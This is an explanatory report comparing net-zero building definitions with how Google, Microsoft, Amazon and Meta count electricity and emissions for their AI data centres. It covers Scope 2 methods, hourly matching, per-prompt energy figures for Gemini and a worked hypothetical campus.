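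For a three-storey office with 50,000 square feet on each floor, the 2024 rule requires 75 kW of on-site capacity. In the sunniest group of climate zones, the off-site equivalent is 131 MWh a year for 15 years, or about 1,970 MWh in total. An owner who could use only certificates would need them for about 5,900 MWh, about three times as much. The rule therefore explicitly penalizes certificates, whereas the 2010 classes only gave them a lower grade.

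### California's code

California requires solar panels on most new homes. The latest version of its code took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Energy Commission, 2026). The commission's manual for single-family houses, *Solar Photovoltaic and Battery Energy Storage Systems*, gives the minimum solar system size for a 2,000-square-foot house as 2.66 kW in one inland climate zone and 4.59 kW in a hotter desert zone.

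The California Energy Commission's *2025 Energy Code Overview* (2025) explains that a designer who uses the computer-modelled route must show that the building does no worse than a standard design on two measures, long-term system cost and source energy. The building does not have to reach zero. Solar panels do not count towards a separate budget for heating, cooling, ventilation and hot water, so a larger array cannot make up for poor insulation. There is a modest exception for a solar system with a battery. California thus puts efficiency first by law, while Pless and Torcellini relied on owners to follow their ranking.

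Under the California Energy Commission's *2025 Multifamily Compliance Manual Chapter 7*, off-site solar can replace panels on the building only through a shared scheme that the Commission has approved. The shared plant must be on the distribution network of the utility or other supplier that serves the building, at less than 100 kV, and no single source can exceed 20 MW. The scheme must perform at least as well as the panels it replaces and lower the building's bills by more than it costs. The building has to stay in the scheme for 20 years, even if it changes hands, unless the owner installs equivalent panels.

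The code also has an additionality rule. Most of the supply must come from plants that the scheme's developers built for it, and the scheme must retire the certificates on behalf of the participants. Unbundled certificates do not qualify. The market-based method that companies use does not require additionality. Energy Code Ace's *9.4 Community-Shared Solar Electric Generation and Storage Systems*, a guide to the code, names the Sacramento Municipal Utility District as the only organisation to have used this route to date.

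### Zero-emission buildings in the United States and Europe

In June 2024 the US Department of Energy published a second definition, the *National Definition of a Zero Emissions Building*, which covers emissions from a building's energy use. It required a building to be among the most efficient, burn no fossil fuel on site except in emergency backup generators, and use only clean energy. An existing building could prove its efficiency with an ENERGY STAR score of at least 75 out of 100, and a new one by using at least 10% less energy than the model code allowed.

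Owners could buy any share of their energy off site, but could not use carbon offsets. Each off-site source had to meet one of four sets of rules:

- the off-site provisions of ASHRAE Standard 228
- the requirements of the EPA's Green Power Partnership
- the Green-e standard for certified renewable energy
- the instructions for federal agencies under a 2021 executive order

An owner could choose the easiest of the four routes, so the limits in Standard 228 applied only to owners who chose that route. The efficiency criterion was the main protection against using purchased power to cover a wasteful building's energy use, because owners could not make up for missing it by doing better on the other criteria.

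The U.S. Department of Energy withdrew its support for the national definition of a zero emissions building in December 2025. In *Removing Support for the National Definition of a Zero Emissions Building* (2025), the department said the definition no longer matched the administration's priorities and urged states, cities and standards bodies to stop using it. An official called the guidance "arbitrary and imprecise" in the department's press release, *Energy Department Rescinds National Definition of "Zero Emissions" Buildings* (2025). The definition was always voluntary, so a city or certifier that had adopted it can keep using it without federal support.

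The European Union's 2024 directive on the energy performance of buildings requires new buildings owned by public bodies to be zero-emission from 2028, and all new buildings from 2030. Member states had until the end of May 2026 to write the directive into national law. A zero-emission building needs very little energy and causes no on-site carbon emissions from fossil fuels. Its annual primary energy use must be covered by renewable energy generated on site or nearby, a renewable energy community, an efficient district heating or cooling system, or carbon-free sources, a broader category than renewables. Where this is not technically or economically feasible, other grid energy can count if it meets criteria that each country sets, so purchased power may qualify in one member state and not in another.

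### The grid as a free store

Annual netting treats the grid as storage. A building exports its surplus on sunny days and takes the same amount back at night or in winter, and the balance does not account for the power plants that run in the meantime. Pless and Torcellini assumed that the grid could always take the surplus and use all of it. Off-grid buildings need batteries and oversized solar arrays instead, and in summer they often have to waste power from the panels.

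Pless and Torcellini also noted that this assumption can fail. If many buildings export at once, the grid may not need the energy, and a building would then need its own storage to keep its zero-energy status. This is likely with solar panels, because those in the same region all produce most at around the same time of day. As more buildings export, their added power may displace output from solar farms instead of fuel at power plants.

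One remedy is to count storage losses. Torcellini's 2017 slides include a "grid storage" method that multiplies imports by 3.15 and exports by 2.34, as if the grid lost about a quarter of the energy it stored. Under this method, an all-electric building that imported 100 MWh would have to export about 135 MWh to reach zero. The Department of Energy's 2015 definition used 3.15 for both, so exporting 100 MWh was enough.

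### Hourly values

A more precise remedy is to give each hour its own source factor. Suppose an all-electric building exports 50 MWh a year around midday and draws 50 MWh a year from the grid in the evening and at night. With a single annual factor, its balance is zero. But if the factor is 1 at midday, when solar farms supply much of the grid, and 2.5 in the evening and at night, when gas plants do, the building draws 125 MWh of source energy and gets credit for only 50 MWh. It is 75 MWh short, and the owner would have to export 125 MWh at midday to reach zero. A battery that moved 20 MWh from midday to the evening would reduce the shortfall to 45 MWh, ignoring battery losses.

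California's code already works this way. Liu (2025) explains that the system-cost factors forecast, over 30 years, what it costs the energy system to supply another unit. The source energy factors count only fossil fuels burned at the building or at the power plants that meet its demand. The commission's manual for single-family houses describes midday exports as low in value because utility solar farms already supply plenty of power then. A house with a qualifying battery needs 25% fewer panels. If the household holds the battery in reserve for power cuts, the controls must return it to daily cycling after 72 hours, because a battery kept full doesn't help the grid.

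Other rules allow a choice of time period. ASHRAE Standard 228 accepts annual average factors, or hourly ones where the data exist. The 2024 US definition accepted annual emission factors or methods that match production with consumption around the clock. Under the EU directive, countries can calculate a building's energy use in monthly, hourly or shorter steps. An owner who can choose has a reason to pick the annual method if the building exports mostly at midday.

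Hourly factors are a looser test than the hourly matching that the GHG Protocol proposed for companies. With factors, a midday surplus can still offset evening use, although each surplus kilowatt-hour offsets less than one kilowatt-hour used in the evening. Hourly matching allows this only if a battery stores the surplus. None of these building rules requires hourly matching.

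## What AI developers report about their electricity

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which own or lease many of the data centres where AI runs, have all claimed to match 100% of their electricity use with renewable or clean power. Google and Microsoft calculate that percentage with their own formulas, whereas an owner who wants to call a building zero energy has to meet a definition that someone else wrote.

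The two Scope 2 methods make the companies easier to compare. Google's figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on its parent company, Alphabet. Microsoft's figures come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), and Amazon's come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon.

| Company | Period | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) |
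|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 |
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 |

Contracts and certificates reduce the three companies' combined emissions of 49 million tonnes by about 40 million. Amazon's figures include its warehouses and shops, and none of the three companies separates AI from its other computing.

Accountants reviewed all these figures, but only for limited assurance, which takes much less work than a full examination. They checked Google's and Microsoft's renewable percentages against each company's own criteria, so their reviews support the arithmetic but not the choice of formula.

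### Google's 100%

Google's chief sustainability officer announced in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) that the company had matched all its electricity use with renewable energy purchases for the ninth year in a row. Ernst & Young set out the formula, in which Google adds up the renewable electricity from its contracts, its own sites and the local grids that supply its facilities, then divides the total by its electricity use for the year.

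In 2025 Google used 43,586,600 MWh of electricity, 97% of it in data centres. It counted an equal amount of renewable electricity, with 32,986,300 MWh from contracts, 24,800 MWh from its own sites and 10,575,500 MWh from local grids. The grid portion, 24% of the total, comes from wind farms, dams and solar plants that serve everyone on those grids. Google counts this grid power first, then adds enough contracted power to reach 100%.

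The formula also ignores location. Google buys surplus renewable power where it is abundant to make up for places where it can't buy enough, so its regional figures are uneven.

| Region | Electricity used (MWh) | Share covered by renewable power allocated to the region | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32,152,900 | 90% | 11,669,400 | 783,700 |
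| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6,307,300 | 95% | 1,101,800 | 134,800 |
| Latin America | 639,700 | 82% | 130,600 | 13,900 |
| Asia Pacific | 4,486,700 | 15% | 2,246,900 | 1,882,600 |
| World | 43,586,600 | 83% | 15,148,700 | 2,815,000 |

Asia Pacific accounts for 10% of Google's electricity use and 67% of its market-based emissions. This is why Google can report 100% renewable electricity and still report 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions. Surplus American wind power counts towards the global percentage, but it doesn't lower the market-based figure for a data centre in Taiwan.

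Google also publishes a stricter measure, the share of its data centres' electricity that carbon-free sources on the same grid supply hour by hour. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), this share averaged 65% in 2025, down from 66% in 2024, and 13% in Asia Pacific. It is 35 points lower than the renewable percentage, even though it also counts nuclear power. A 65% average leaves about 15 million MWh of the data centres' use without carbon-free supply on the same grid in the same hour.

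Brandt also reported that Google's Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 2% in 2025 while its electricity demand rose by 37%, and presented this as evidence that Google can grow without raising its emissions. The claim depends on the market-based method. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2024 average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh for the grids that supply Google's data centres, and a market-based figure of 94 grams. Dividing Google's 2025 emissions by its electricity use gives about 348 grams with the location-based method and 65 grams with the market-based method. The grids were no cleaner on average, so Google's location-based emissions must have risen about as fast as its demand, and all of the improvement in the market-based figure came from contracts and certificates.

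### Microsoft's two formulas

Microsoft's market-based emissions rose more than tenfold in a single year. Its fiscal years end in June, so fiscal 2025 began in July 2024.

| Fiscal year | Electricity (million MWh) | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) | "Matched" renewable share | "Direct" renewable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.8 | 4,328,916 | 456,119 | 95% | – |
| 2021 | 13.6 | 5,010,667 | 429,405 | 95% | – |
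| 2022 | 18.2 | 6,381,250 | 288,029 | 100% | 62% |
| 2023 | 23.6 | 8,077,403 | 393,134 | 100% | 59% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 9,955,368 | 259,090 | 100% | 78% |
| 2025 | 37.0 | 12,030,556 | 2,707,428 | 93% | 100% |

Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, Microsoft's electricity use rose by 24% and its location-based emissions by 21%. If its market-based emissions had also risen by 21%, they would have reached about 313,000 tonnes. They were about 2.4 million tonnes higher than that, mostly because of a change in what Microsoft buys.

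Until February 2025, Microsoft used "spot" certificates to cover the electricity that its long-term contracts did not. It defines these as unbundled certificates, bought outside any utility contract, that the seller delivers in full within two years. Microsoft then ended the programme and excluded spot certificates from its figures for all of fiscal 2025. In its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), Microsoft called the certificates "non-additional" and said it preferred to spend the money on projects that add new power to grids.

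Microsoft's earlier market-based figures were low largely because it had bought certificates. The new figure is closer to what its long-term contracts cover, and the tenfold increase does not mean that the power plants supplying Microsoft emitted ten times as much. Three-quarters of the increase was in Asia, where market-based emissions rose from 232,566 to 2,048,573 tonnes. In North America they stayed close to zero, at 1,232 tonnes, although location-based emissions there were 6.27 million tonnes.

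Microsoft could report 100% renewable electricity in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 because it had two formulas. Both count power from its own sites and long-term contracts. The "matched" share also counts spot certificates but not the renewable power already on the grid, and the "direct" share does the reverse. The matched share was 100% in fiscal 2024 and 93% in fiscal 2025, while the direct share rose from 78% to 100%.

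Without spot certificates, renewable power covered only 78% of Microsoft's electricity use in fiscal 2024, even counting the grid's renewable power. The certificates must therefore have covered at least 22%, or about 6.6 million MWh. In fiscal 2025, long-term contracts and on-site power covered 93%, and the grid's renewable power covered the other 7%.

Microsoft had planned to reach 100% direct renewable electricity by 2025, and it published the lower direct shares for earlier years, so it did not invent the direct formula to hide the change. Its rule on grid power also seems stricter than Google's. Microsoft counts the renewable part of a grid only where a utility or government retires certificates for all customers, or where nobody makes separate claims to that power. It counts none where data are missing.

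But the wording can confuse readers. Microsoft says in its sustainability report that it "matched 100%" of its fiscal 2025 electricity use with renewable energy. Its data sheet lists 34.5 million MWh of "total matched renewable electricity" for that year, against 37.0 million MWh used. "Matched" refers to the direct formula in one document and to the older formula in the other.

The 2.5 million MWh that Microsoft left unmatched can't be the source of all 2.7 million tonnes, because that would mean about 1.1 tonnes per MWh, nearly twice the average of the Asian grids it uses. Some of the contracts behind the 93% were therefore probably in different markets from the electricity they matched.

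Microsoft's total emissions rose by 25% that year, by its own criteria. Scopes 1 and 2, which were affected by a change in purchasing, accounted for about three-fifths of the increase, so the 25% is not a reliable measure of data centre growth.

### Amazon and Meta

Amazon reported that it had matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34% in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025*. The matching figure was already at 100%, so it could not reflect this rise. S&P Global (2026) interpreted the rise as a sign that Amazon relies partly on conventional power plants as it builds more data centres.

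Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* puts Scope 2 at 5% of Amazon's footprint, using the market-based figure. With the location-based figure, which Amazon gives in a footnote to its reviewed schedule, electricity would be about 22% of a larger total. Amazon's total was 80.85 million tonnes in 2025, and the company aims to reach net zero by 2040.

The three companies also differ in how they treat electricity not covered by clean-energy purchases. In the United States, Amazon uses a residual mix that excludes clean power sold under one certification scheme, Green-e. Google and Microsoft use ordinary grid averages outside Europe, and Google says that comprehensive residual figures exist only for Europe. Two companies with identical purchases in Virginia could therefore report different market-based emissions.

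Meta has gone furthest in questioning its own target. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reported on 19 November that the company was "re-evaluating" its goal, set in 2020, of net-zero emissions by 2030. Its emissions rose by 45% in 2025 and its electricity use by 35%. Two Meta executives wrote that they had expected steady growth and falling clean energy costs, but that "the reality has been far more complex." They gave no new date. Meta is also reconsidering its carbon intensity target, according to *Meta to re-evaluate 'timelines' for 2030 net zero goal* (BusinessGreen, 2026).

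Meta's net emissions rose 45% to 11.8 million tonnes, while its location-based total was 21.7 million, according to *Meta Rethinks Its 2030 Net-Zero Goal* (Faisal, 2026). Both figures cover all the emissions Meta reports, including those from its suppliers, whereas the other companies' figures cover only Scope 2.

Meta has contracted more than 30 gigawatts of clean power, but less than half of that capacity is generating power so far. Harder reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, with more than 5,200 megawatts of capacity, to serve Meta's data centres. Meta's 2025 emissions do not yet reflect the full effect of its biggest gas projects. If a utility burns the gas, the emissions count towards Meta's Scope 2, and annual contracts for wind and solar power elsewhere could still lower the market-based figure.

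Of the four companies, Meta has come closest to saying that its computing is already net zero. It says in its *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* that it has maintained net-zero emissions in its operations since 2020. That claim covers the data centres it runs, while the 2030 goal also covers suppliers. Google stopped claiming carbon neutrality after 2022, according to ESG Dive, and Microsoft stopped tracking a separate carbon-neutral measure when it dropped spot certificates.

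### One Gemini prompt

Company totals don't show how much electricity an AI product uses. Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured this for text prompts in the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant. They found that the median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and caused 0.03 grams of emissions.

They first identified every model that serves the app, including smaller ones that sort and rank prompts, and the machines that run them. They metered those machines at their power supplies and added the energy used by idle reserve machines and by the data centre's cooling and power conversion. They then divided each model's energy by the number of prompts it handled.

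| Where the electricity goes | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory in the host machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

Many earlier studies measured only the chips, often in tests on busy machines. The researchers got 0.10 Wh when they similarly counted only the chips and used only the most efficient tenth of data centres. The fuller boundary gives a result 2.4 times as high.

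The study leaves out networks outside the data centre, the user's phone or computer, data storage and model training. It covers only text prompts, not image or video generation. The training omission matters most for a claim about AI computing as a whole, because training a model uses a lot of electricity.

The median also doesn't reflect the heaviest use. The researchers ranked the models by average energy per prompt, found the one that served the middle prompt, and used that model's average as the median. If 60% of prompts went to a model averaging 0.24 Wh and 40% to one averaging 2 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 0.94 Wh. The researchers chose the median because a few heavy prompts can distort a mean, which is reasonable for describing a typical user. But multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give the app's total electricity use.

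To get from energy to emissions, they multiplied the energy by an emission factor and added a share of the emissions from making the hardware and from direct sources:

emissions per prompt = energy per prompt × emission factor + (hardware and direct emissions ÷ number of prompts)

The factor was Google's market-based average for 2024, 94 grams per kWh. The grid average was 345 grams, and Google subtracted 251 for the clean energy it had bought. The choice changes the result considerably:

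| Emission factor | Electricity (grams) | Hardware and direct emissions (grams) | Total (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based, 94 g per kWh | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Grid average, 345 g per kWh | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.093 |

Calculated with the grid average, the prompt's emissions are nearly three times the figure Google published. Manufacturing the hardware accounts for 11% of that total, compared with about 30% under the market-based method.

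The researchers also reported that emissions per median prompt had fallen 44-fold in a year. Most of this came from greater efficiency, as energy per prompt fell 33-fold, mainly because of better models. The rest came largely from the market-based factor, which fell from 135 to 94 grams. With the grid-average factor, which fell only from 366 to 345 grams, emissions per prompt would have fallen about 35-fold.

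Google describes its May 2025 result as a point-in-time analysis and expects energy per prompt to change with new models and new user habits, so the result is a weak guide to how much energy a prompt uses today.

### Figures from other labs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used about 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues objected that he had not explained what the figure covered or how OpenAI had calculated it. It could cover the chips alone or the whole data centre, and it is an average, while Google's figure is a median. Readers therefore can't tell from the two figures which company's assistant uses less electricity.

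Mistral, a French AI developer, published more detail about its method. Its life-cycle assessment of the Mistral Large 2 model, done with the French environment agency and a consulting firm, reported 1.14 grams of emissions for a typical response of 400 tokens (pieces of words). That is about 35 times Google's published figure, and about 12 times Google's figure when calculated with average grid emissions. Differences between the models and their hardware may explain some of the gap. But the two companies also counted different things and measured responses of different lengths, so the ratio is weak evidence of which company's model is cleaner.

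Boundaries can make a large difference even when the model is the same. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released for anyone to run. One implied about 580 prompts per kWh and the other about 3,600, a sixfold difference.

None of these per-prompt figures gives a lab's total emissions. A lab's total depends on how much computing it uses, including for training, and on which company has to count the electricity.

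### Who counts rented computing

Google, Microsoft and Amazon count emissions from operations they control. Amazon defines control as the authority to introduce and carry out operating policies at a site or for an asset. A lab that rents Amazon's servers doesn't have that authority, so emissions from the servers' electricity fall in the lab's Scope 3. Anthropic has rented computing from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI from Microsoft. The cloud companies' totals include the electricity for this computing but don't break it down by customer.

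A company can also rent space in a building and install its own servers. Google counts the servers' electricity in Scope 2 and the building's overhead, such as cooling and lighting, in Scope 3. Emissions from this overhead came to 555,000 tonnes in 2025. Microsoft says it includes leased assets in Scopes 1 and 2. Suppose each company's servers used 500,000 MWh in a rented building where overhead added 54% to that, the industry average. Google would count 500,000 MWh in Scope 2 and 270,000 MWh in Scope 3, while Microsoft's rule would put all 770,000 MWh in Scopes 1 and 2.

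The difference matters because the large companies rent so much data centre space themselves. The data centres Microsoft lists as its own used about 16 million MWh in fiscal 2025, or 43% of its electricity. Leased data centres, offices and other sites used the remaining 21 million. In Asia, the data centres it owns used only 0.7 million of its 5.5 million MWh.

A lab that reports its Scope 3 emissions also has to choose how to calculate them. It can use the cloud company's figures for the region where the servers run. The table applies Microsoft's regional averages to a hypothetical lab that uses 1 million MWh a year, a steady load of about 114 megawatts.

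| Region and fiscal year | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 2025 | 300,000 | 59 |
| Asia, 2024 | 576,000 | 53,000 |
| Asia, 2025 | 572,000 | 373,000 |

Using the market-based figures, the lab could report almost no emissions from its electricity in North America without buying any clean power itself. In Asia, its reported emissions would have risen sevenfold between the two years, even if the lab had changed nothing, because Microsoft stopped buying spot certificates. Google uses its suppliers' market-based data where they are available, so a lab that did the same would be following common practice.

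A lab can also estimate its emissions from what it spends. Microsoft does this for many of its suppliers, multiplying its spending with each one by that supplier's emissions per dollar of revenue. Microsoft's own emissions in fiscal 2025 were 75 tonnes per million dollars of revenue, so a lab that paid Microsoft $1 billion would record about 75,000 tonnes. That average includes revenue from office software and games, which probably need much less electricity per dollar than AI computing. The estimate would also be the same whether the lab's servers ran in Sweden or in Singapore.

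## Four views on what a computing claim may count

The companies' figures differ because their counting rules differ, but also because they run different data centres on different grids. To separate the two causes, suppose a single invented campus draws 100 megawatts (MW) all year. Every input is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Electricity used | 876,000 MWh a year, spread evenly over every hour |
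| Emissions from the local grid | 0.4 tonnes per MWh in every hour |
| Clean power bought | 876,000 MWh a year, under contracts with wind and solar farms |
| Share of the campus's use that these purchases match in the same hour on the same grid | 65% |
| Emissions that each purchased MWh displaces | 0.7 tonnes |
| Emissions from making the hardware | 50,000 tonnes a year |
| Land | One square kilometre |

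The 65% is the same as the hourly share Google reported for 2025. The 0.7 tonnes is higher than the grid average because new wind and solar farms mostly displace coal and gas plants, while the average also includes dams and reactors.

### The campus in the building classes

A campus of this size would need about eight square kilometres of solar panels to meet its electricity demand, so covering the whole site with them would supply only about an eighth of its electricity. The owner would have to buy the rest, which makes the campus at best an NZEB:D in Pless and Torcellini's system.

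Even class D requires a campus to install whatever on-site renewables are feasible and to buy from recently built plants. A campus with bare roofs, or one that relied on certificates from a fifty-year-old dam, would have no class, although either could report zero under the current market-based rules. The owner also has to check the balance every year. If the wind and solar farms produced 5% less than expected, the campus would be 43,800 MWh short, and Pless and Torcellini would call it a "near" net-zero building for that year.

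Pless and Torcellini suggest a definition of the site that includes adjoining property across a public road, and separate plots with the same owner if a private right-of-way connects them. An owner with enough money could therefore move up from class D to class B by buying seven square kilometres of neighbouring farmland and covering it with panels. The servers would use as much electricity as before, and at night they would still run on whatever the grid supplied.

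The comparison with buildings doesn't hold in two respects. First, the classes separate buildings that can supply themselves from buildings that can't, and hardly any large AI campus can. Second, class D covers both buying the cheapest certificates that qualify and paying for geothermal power that runs through the night, and most of the argument about computing is over the difference between those two purchases.

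The other problem is the requirement to cut energy use first. An office serves a fairly fixed purpose, so an engineer can compare it with an ordinary office of the same size. A data centre has no such baseline, because the amount of computing isn't fixed. Google reported that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, yet the company's total electricity use rose. Under a building rule, the fall per prompt would count as efficiency, but the rule has no way to limit the total.

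### Gas turbines on the site

Some operators generate their power on site with gas. Nickelsburg (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent to use up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity at the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia, which will have no grid connection and will run only on natural gas generators. Google's sustainability chief, Kate Brandt, said her company had not ruled out gas for new data centres in the short term, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

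A gas turbine is as close to the servers as a rooftop panel, but it earns no credit in the building classes because its fuel isn't renewable. An off-grid campus also can't export solar power to balance its gas. Pless and Torcellini would accept an off-grid building as net zero only if its backup energy were also renewable, such as wood pellets or biodiesel.

Company accounts treat the same turbines differently. If the invented campus generated all its electricity from gas, at an assumed 0.45 tonnes per MWh, it would emit about 394,000 tonnes a year, all in Scope 1. The owner would buy no electricity, so both of its Scope 2 figures would be zero, and a reader who compared only Scope 2 figures would rank the gas campus as the cleanest. Energy certificates couldn't reduce the 394,000 tonnes because they apply only to purchased electricity.

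At the same assumed rate, generators that supplied 1.35 gigawatts all year would emit about 5.3 million tonnes, roughly twice Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 figure for fiscal 2025. Whether Microsoft would have to report those emissions in its own Scope 1 would depend on how much control it had over the generators.

The calculations that follow assume that the invented campus takes its electricity from the grid.

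### Counting a year's purchases

Under the current market-based method, the owner sets 876,000 MWh of purchases against 876,000 MWh of use and reports 0 tonnes.

Many large buyers of clean power want to keep this option. In April 2026 a group of them asked the GHG Protocol to make its stricter proposals optional. ESG Today's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol* counted 48 companies among the signatories, alongside climate groups such as Ceres. The companies have more than $4.7 trillion in annual revenue. The Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA) has made the same request on behalf of its members.

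Their best argument is that a simple rule brings in more customers for clean power. A wind farm developer often needs a customer to commit for many years before a bank will lend. Miranda Ballentine, a former head of the association who now advises a consultancy that signed the letter, told Insurance Journal (2026) that such purchases are "what's keeping clean energy afloat right now". A Patagonia manager worried that the clothing company's suppliers would also have to find matching power, and expected stricter rules to discourage investment. In a survey reported in GHG Management Institute's *Limitations of Hourly Matching Claims* (2025), nearly 80% of energy customers doubted they could buy time-matched clean power within smaller market areas.

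The place requirement could also make contracts smaller. A retailer with shops on ten grids can now combine their electricity use in one contract with a large wind farm. If each shop's power had to come from its own grid, the retailer would need ten small contracts, and few developers would offer them. STX Group's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026) reports that opponents raised this point in the GHG Protocol's consultation. STX trades certificates, so it has a stake in the outcome.

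If only matched hours counted, 306,600 MWh of the invented campus's contracted power would no longer help its owner's claim, and the owner might contract for less power. Some evidence suggests that uncertainty over the rules already affects buyers. John Powers, formerly of Schneider Electric, told Trellis that fewer businesses had signed wind and solar contracts in 2026, partly because they were waiting for the rules. But he also blamed high prices caused by demand from data centre companies, so the slowdown doesn't show how much the rules matter.

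Supporters of annual counting mostly defend its effect on investment and seldom argue that zero accurately describes the electricity a company used. Matthew Brander, a University of Edinburgh researcher who was on the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 working group until January 2026, told Insurance Journal that current rules let companies claim electricity they could not physically have used. If the purpose is to encourage buying, the owner could publish the 876,000 MWh it bought and still report the emissions of the grid. In a statement to The Irish Times (*Amazon, Meta and Big Tech’s bid to rewrite the rules*, 2024), Meta credited the market-based method with letting it match all its electricity use since 2020, and cited its history of bringing new projects to the grid. Meta could cite that history even if it reported emissions above zero.

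### Counting only the same hour and the same grid

Under the GHG Protocol, Scope 2 covers energy that a company both buys and uses. Without storage, a company can't use a solar farm's noon electricity at night, so supporters of hourly matching don't want that electricity to lower the Scope 2 figure for night-time use.

The rule counts, for each hour, the smaller of two amounts:

matched electricity = sum over all hours of min(electricity used, clean power bought on the same grid)

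Suppose the campus's contracts supply 180 MWh during a windy hour at midday and 20 MWh during a calm hour at night, and the campus uses 100 MWh in each. It buys and uses 200 MWh in total, so annual netting would give a 100% match. Hourly matching counts 100 MWh at midday and 20 MWh at night, which is 60% of the campus's use. The midday surplus goes to other users and doesn't count.

At the assumed 65% over the whole year, 306,600 MWh remain unmatched. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the owner reports about 122,600 tonnes.

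That figure depends on the assumptions. Under the GHG Protocol's proposal, the owner would apply a residual mix to the unmatched hours. If that mix emitted 0.5 tonnes per MWh, the figure would rise to about 153,300 tonnes. If the wind and solar farms were on another grid, none of their output would count, and the owner would report at least 350,400 tonnes.

Google is the best-known corporate supporter of matching by hour and by deliverable region. NewClimate Institute (2024), a climate research group, listed Google, Vodafone, AstraZeneca and Iron Mountain Data Centers as backers of a coalition for round-the-clock clean power. Google began using time-stamped certificates for its own claims in 2025, although Brandt told Trellis they were still scarce. The association of Europe's grid operators also supports hourly and regional matching.

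In June 2026 seventeen researchers, from Princeton, TU Berlin and elsewhere, wrote to the GHG Protocol in support of both conditions. In the letter, published by the Clean Air Task Force (2026), they argue that companies can now reach zero using only plants that already existed or that developers would probably have built anyway. Certificates from sunny hours on sunny grids are plentiful and cheap. A rule that also required certificates for still winter nights would make those certificates expensive, and the higher price would help pay for batteries, geothermal plants and reactors.

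According to Clean Air Task Force's *Seventeen leading energy experts urge Greenhouse Gas Protocol to advance scope 2* (2026), the researchers accept that fewer companies would be able to report zero but call this "a strength rather than a defect", partly because a company that can't reach zero through purchases may look for other ways to cut emissions. One signatory, Wilson Ricks, works for the task force and sat on the group that drafted the proposal.

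Some of the practical objections to hourly matching hardly apply to the invented campus. Henry Richardson of WattTime, a nonprofit that analyses grid emissions, warned in Insurance Journal that the accounting burden would fall hardest on small companies. The most popular exemption in the consultation was for users below 50,000 MWh a year, and the campus uses more than 17 times that. Companies without hourly meter data could assume they used the same amount of electricity every hour. This would be a rough estimate for most buildings, but a close one for servers that run all day and night.

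Some people who also dislike annual counting raise a more serious objection. Matching shows that a wind farm was running on the right grid at the right time, but so were many other plants. University of Edinburgh Business School (2025) argued that a company can attribute its power to one of them only if it caused that plant's power to exist. Its later paper, *Six things wrong with the GHG Protocol's proposals for market-based scope 2* (2025), suggests adding this requirement to the conditions on time and place. In August 2026, WattTime (2026) complained to the GHG Protocol that the proposals contained no additionality requirement. The seventeen researchers also want one, as a limit on the age of the plants. They regard hourly matching as an improvement even without that limit, because hourly matching would make zero much harder to reach.

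### Counting the local grid mix

An owner who counts only the average mix of the local grid reports 350,400 tonnes, whatever the owner has bought.

The physical case for this figure is that every plant on a grid feeds the same wires, so a contract with one plant changes who pays whom but not where the current flows. The GHG Management Institute, a nonprofit that trains emissions accountants, argues in *What is GHG Accounting?* that an inventory becomes "physically meaningless" if companies divide up emissions by contract alone. Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui (2018) had already criticised the market-based method on similar grounds in *Creative accounting*. They said that managers and investors need accurate figures to decide where to cut emissions, and they expected the method to misdirect effort.

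Local averages also add up to the grid's total emissions. Suppose the campus's grid generates 10 million MWh a year and emits 4 million tonnes. If every user reports the average of 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the reports total 4 million tonnes. Now suppose the campus reports zero because it has contracts with wind farms on that grid. The other users would have to raise their factor to about 0.44 to keep the total correct. If they keep using 0.4, as many companies would, 350,400 tonnes of the grid's emissions go unreported.

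Campaigners have used the location-based figure against AI developers. Computer Weekly's *Google slams claims it's 'misleading' the public with its GHG emissions data* quotes Franz Ressel of the Kairos Fellowship, an advocacy group, as saying that Google used clean energy bought elsewhere to "obscure real emissions". Google replied that the group had distorted the facts, and that its own reporting followed the GHG Protocol and was checked by a third party. Both can be right. Ressel overstated his case when he said that Google reported only market-based emissions, since it also publishes the location-based figure. But he also complained that Google puts the less flattering data in appendices, which few readers look at.

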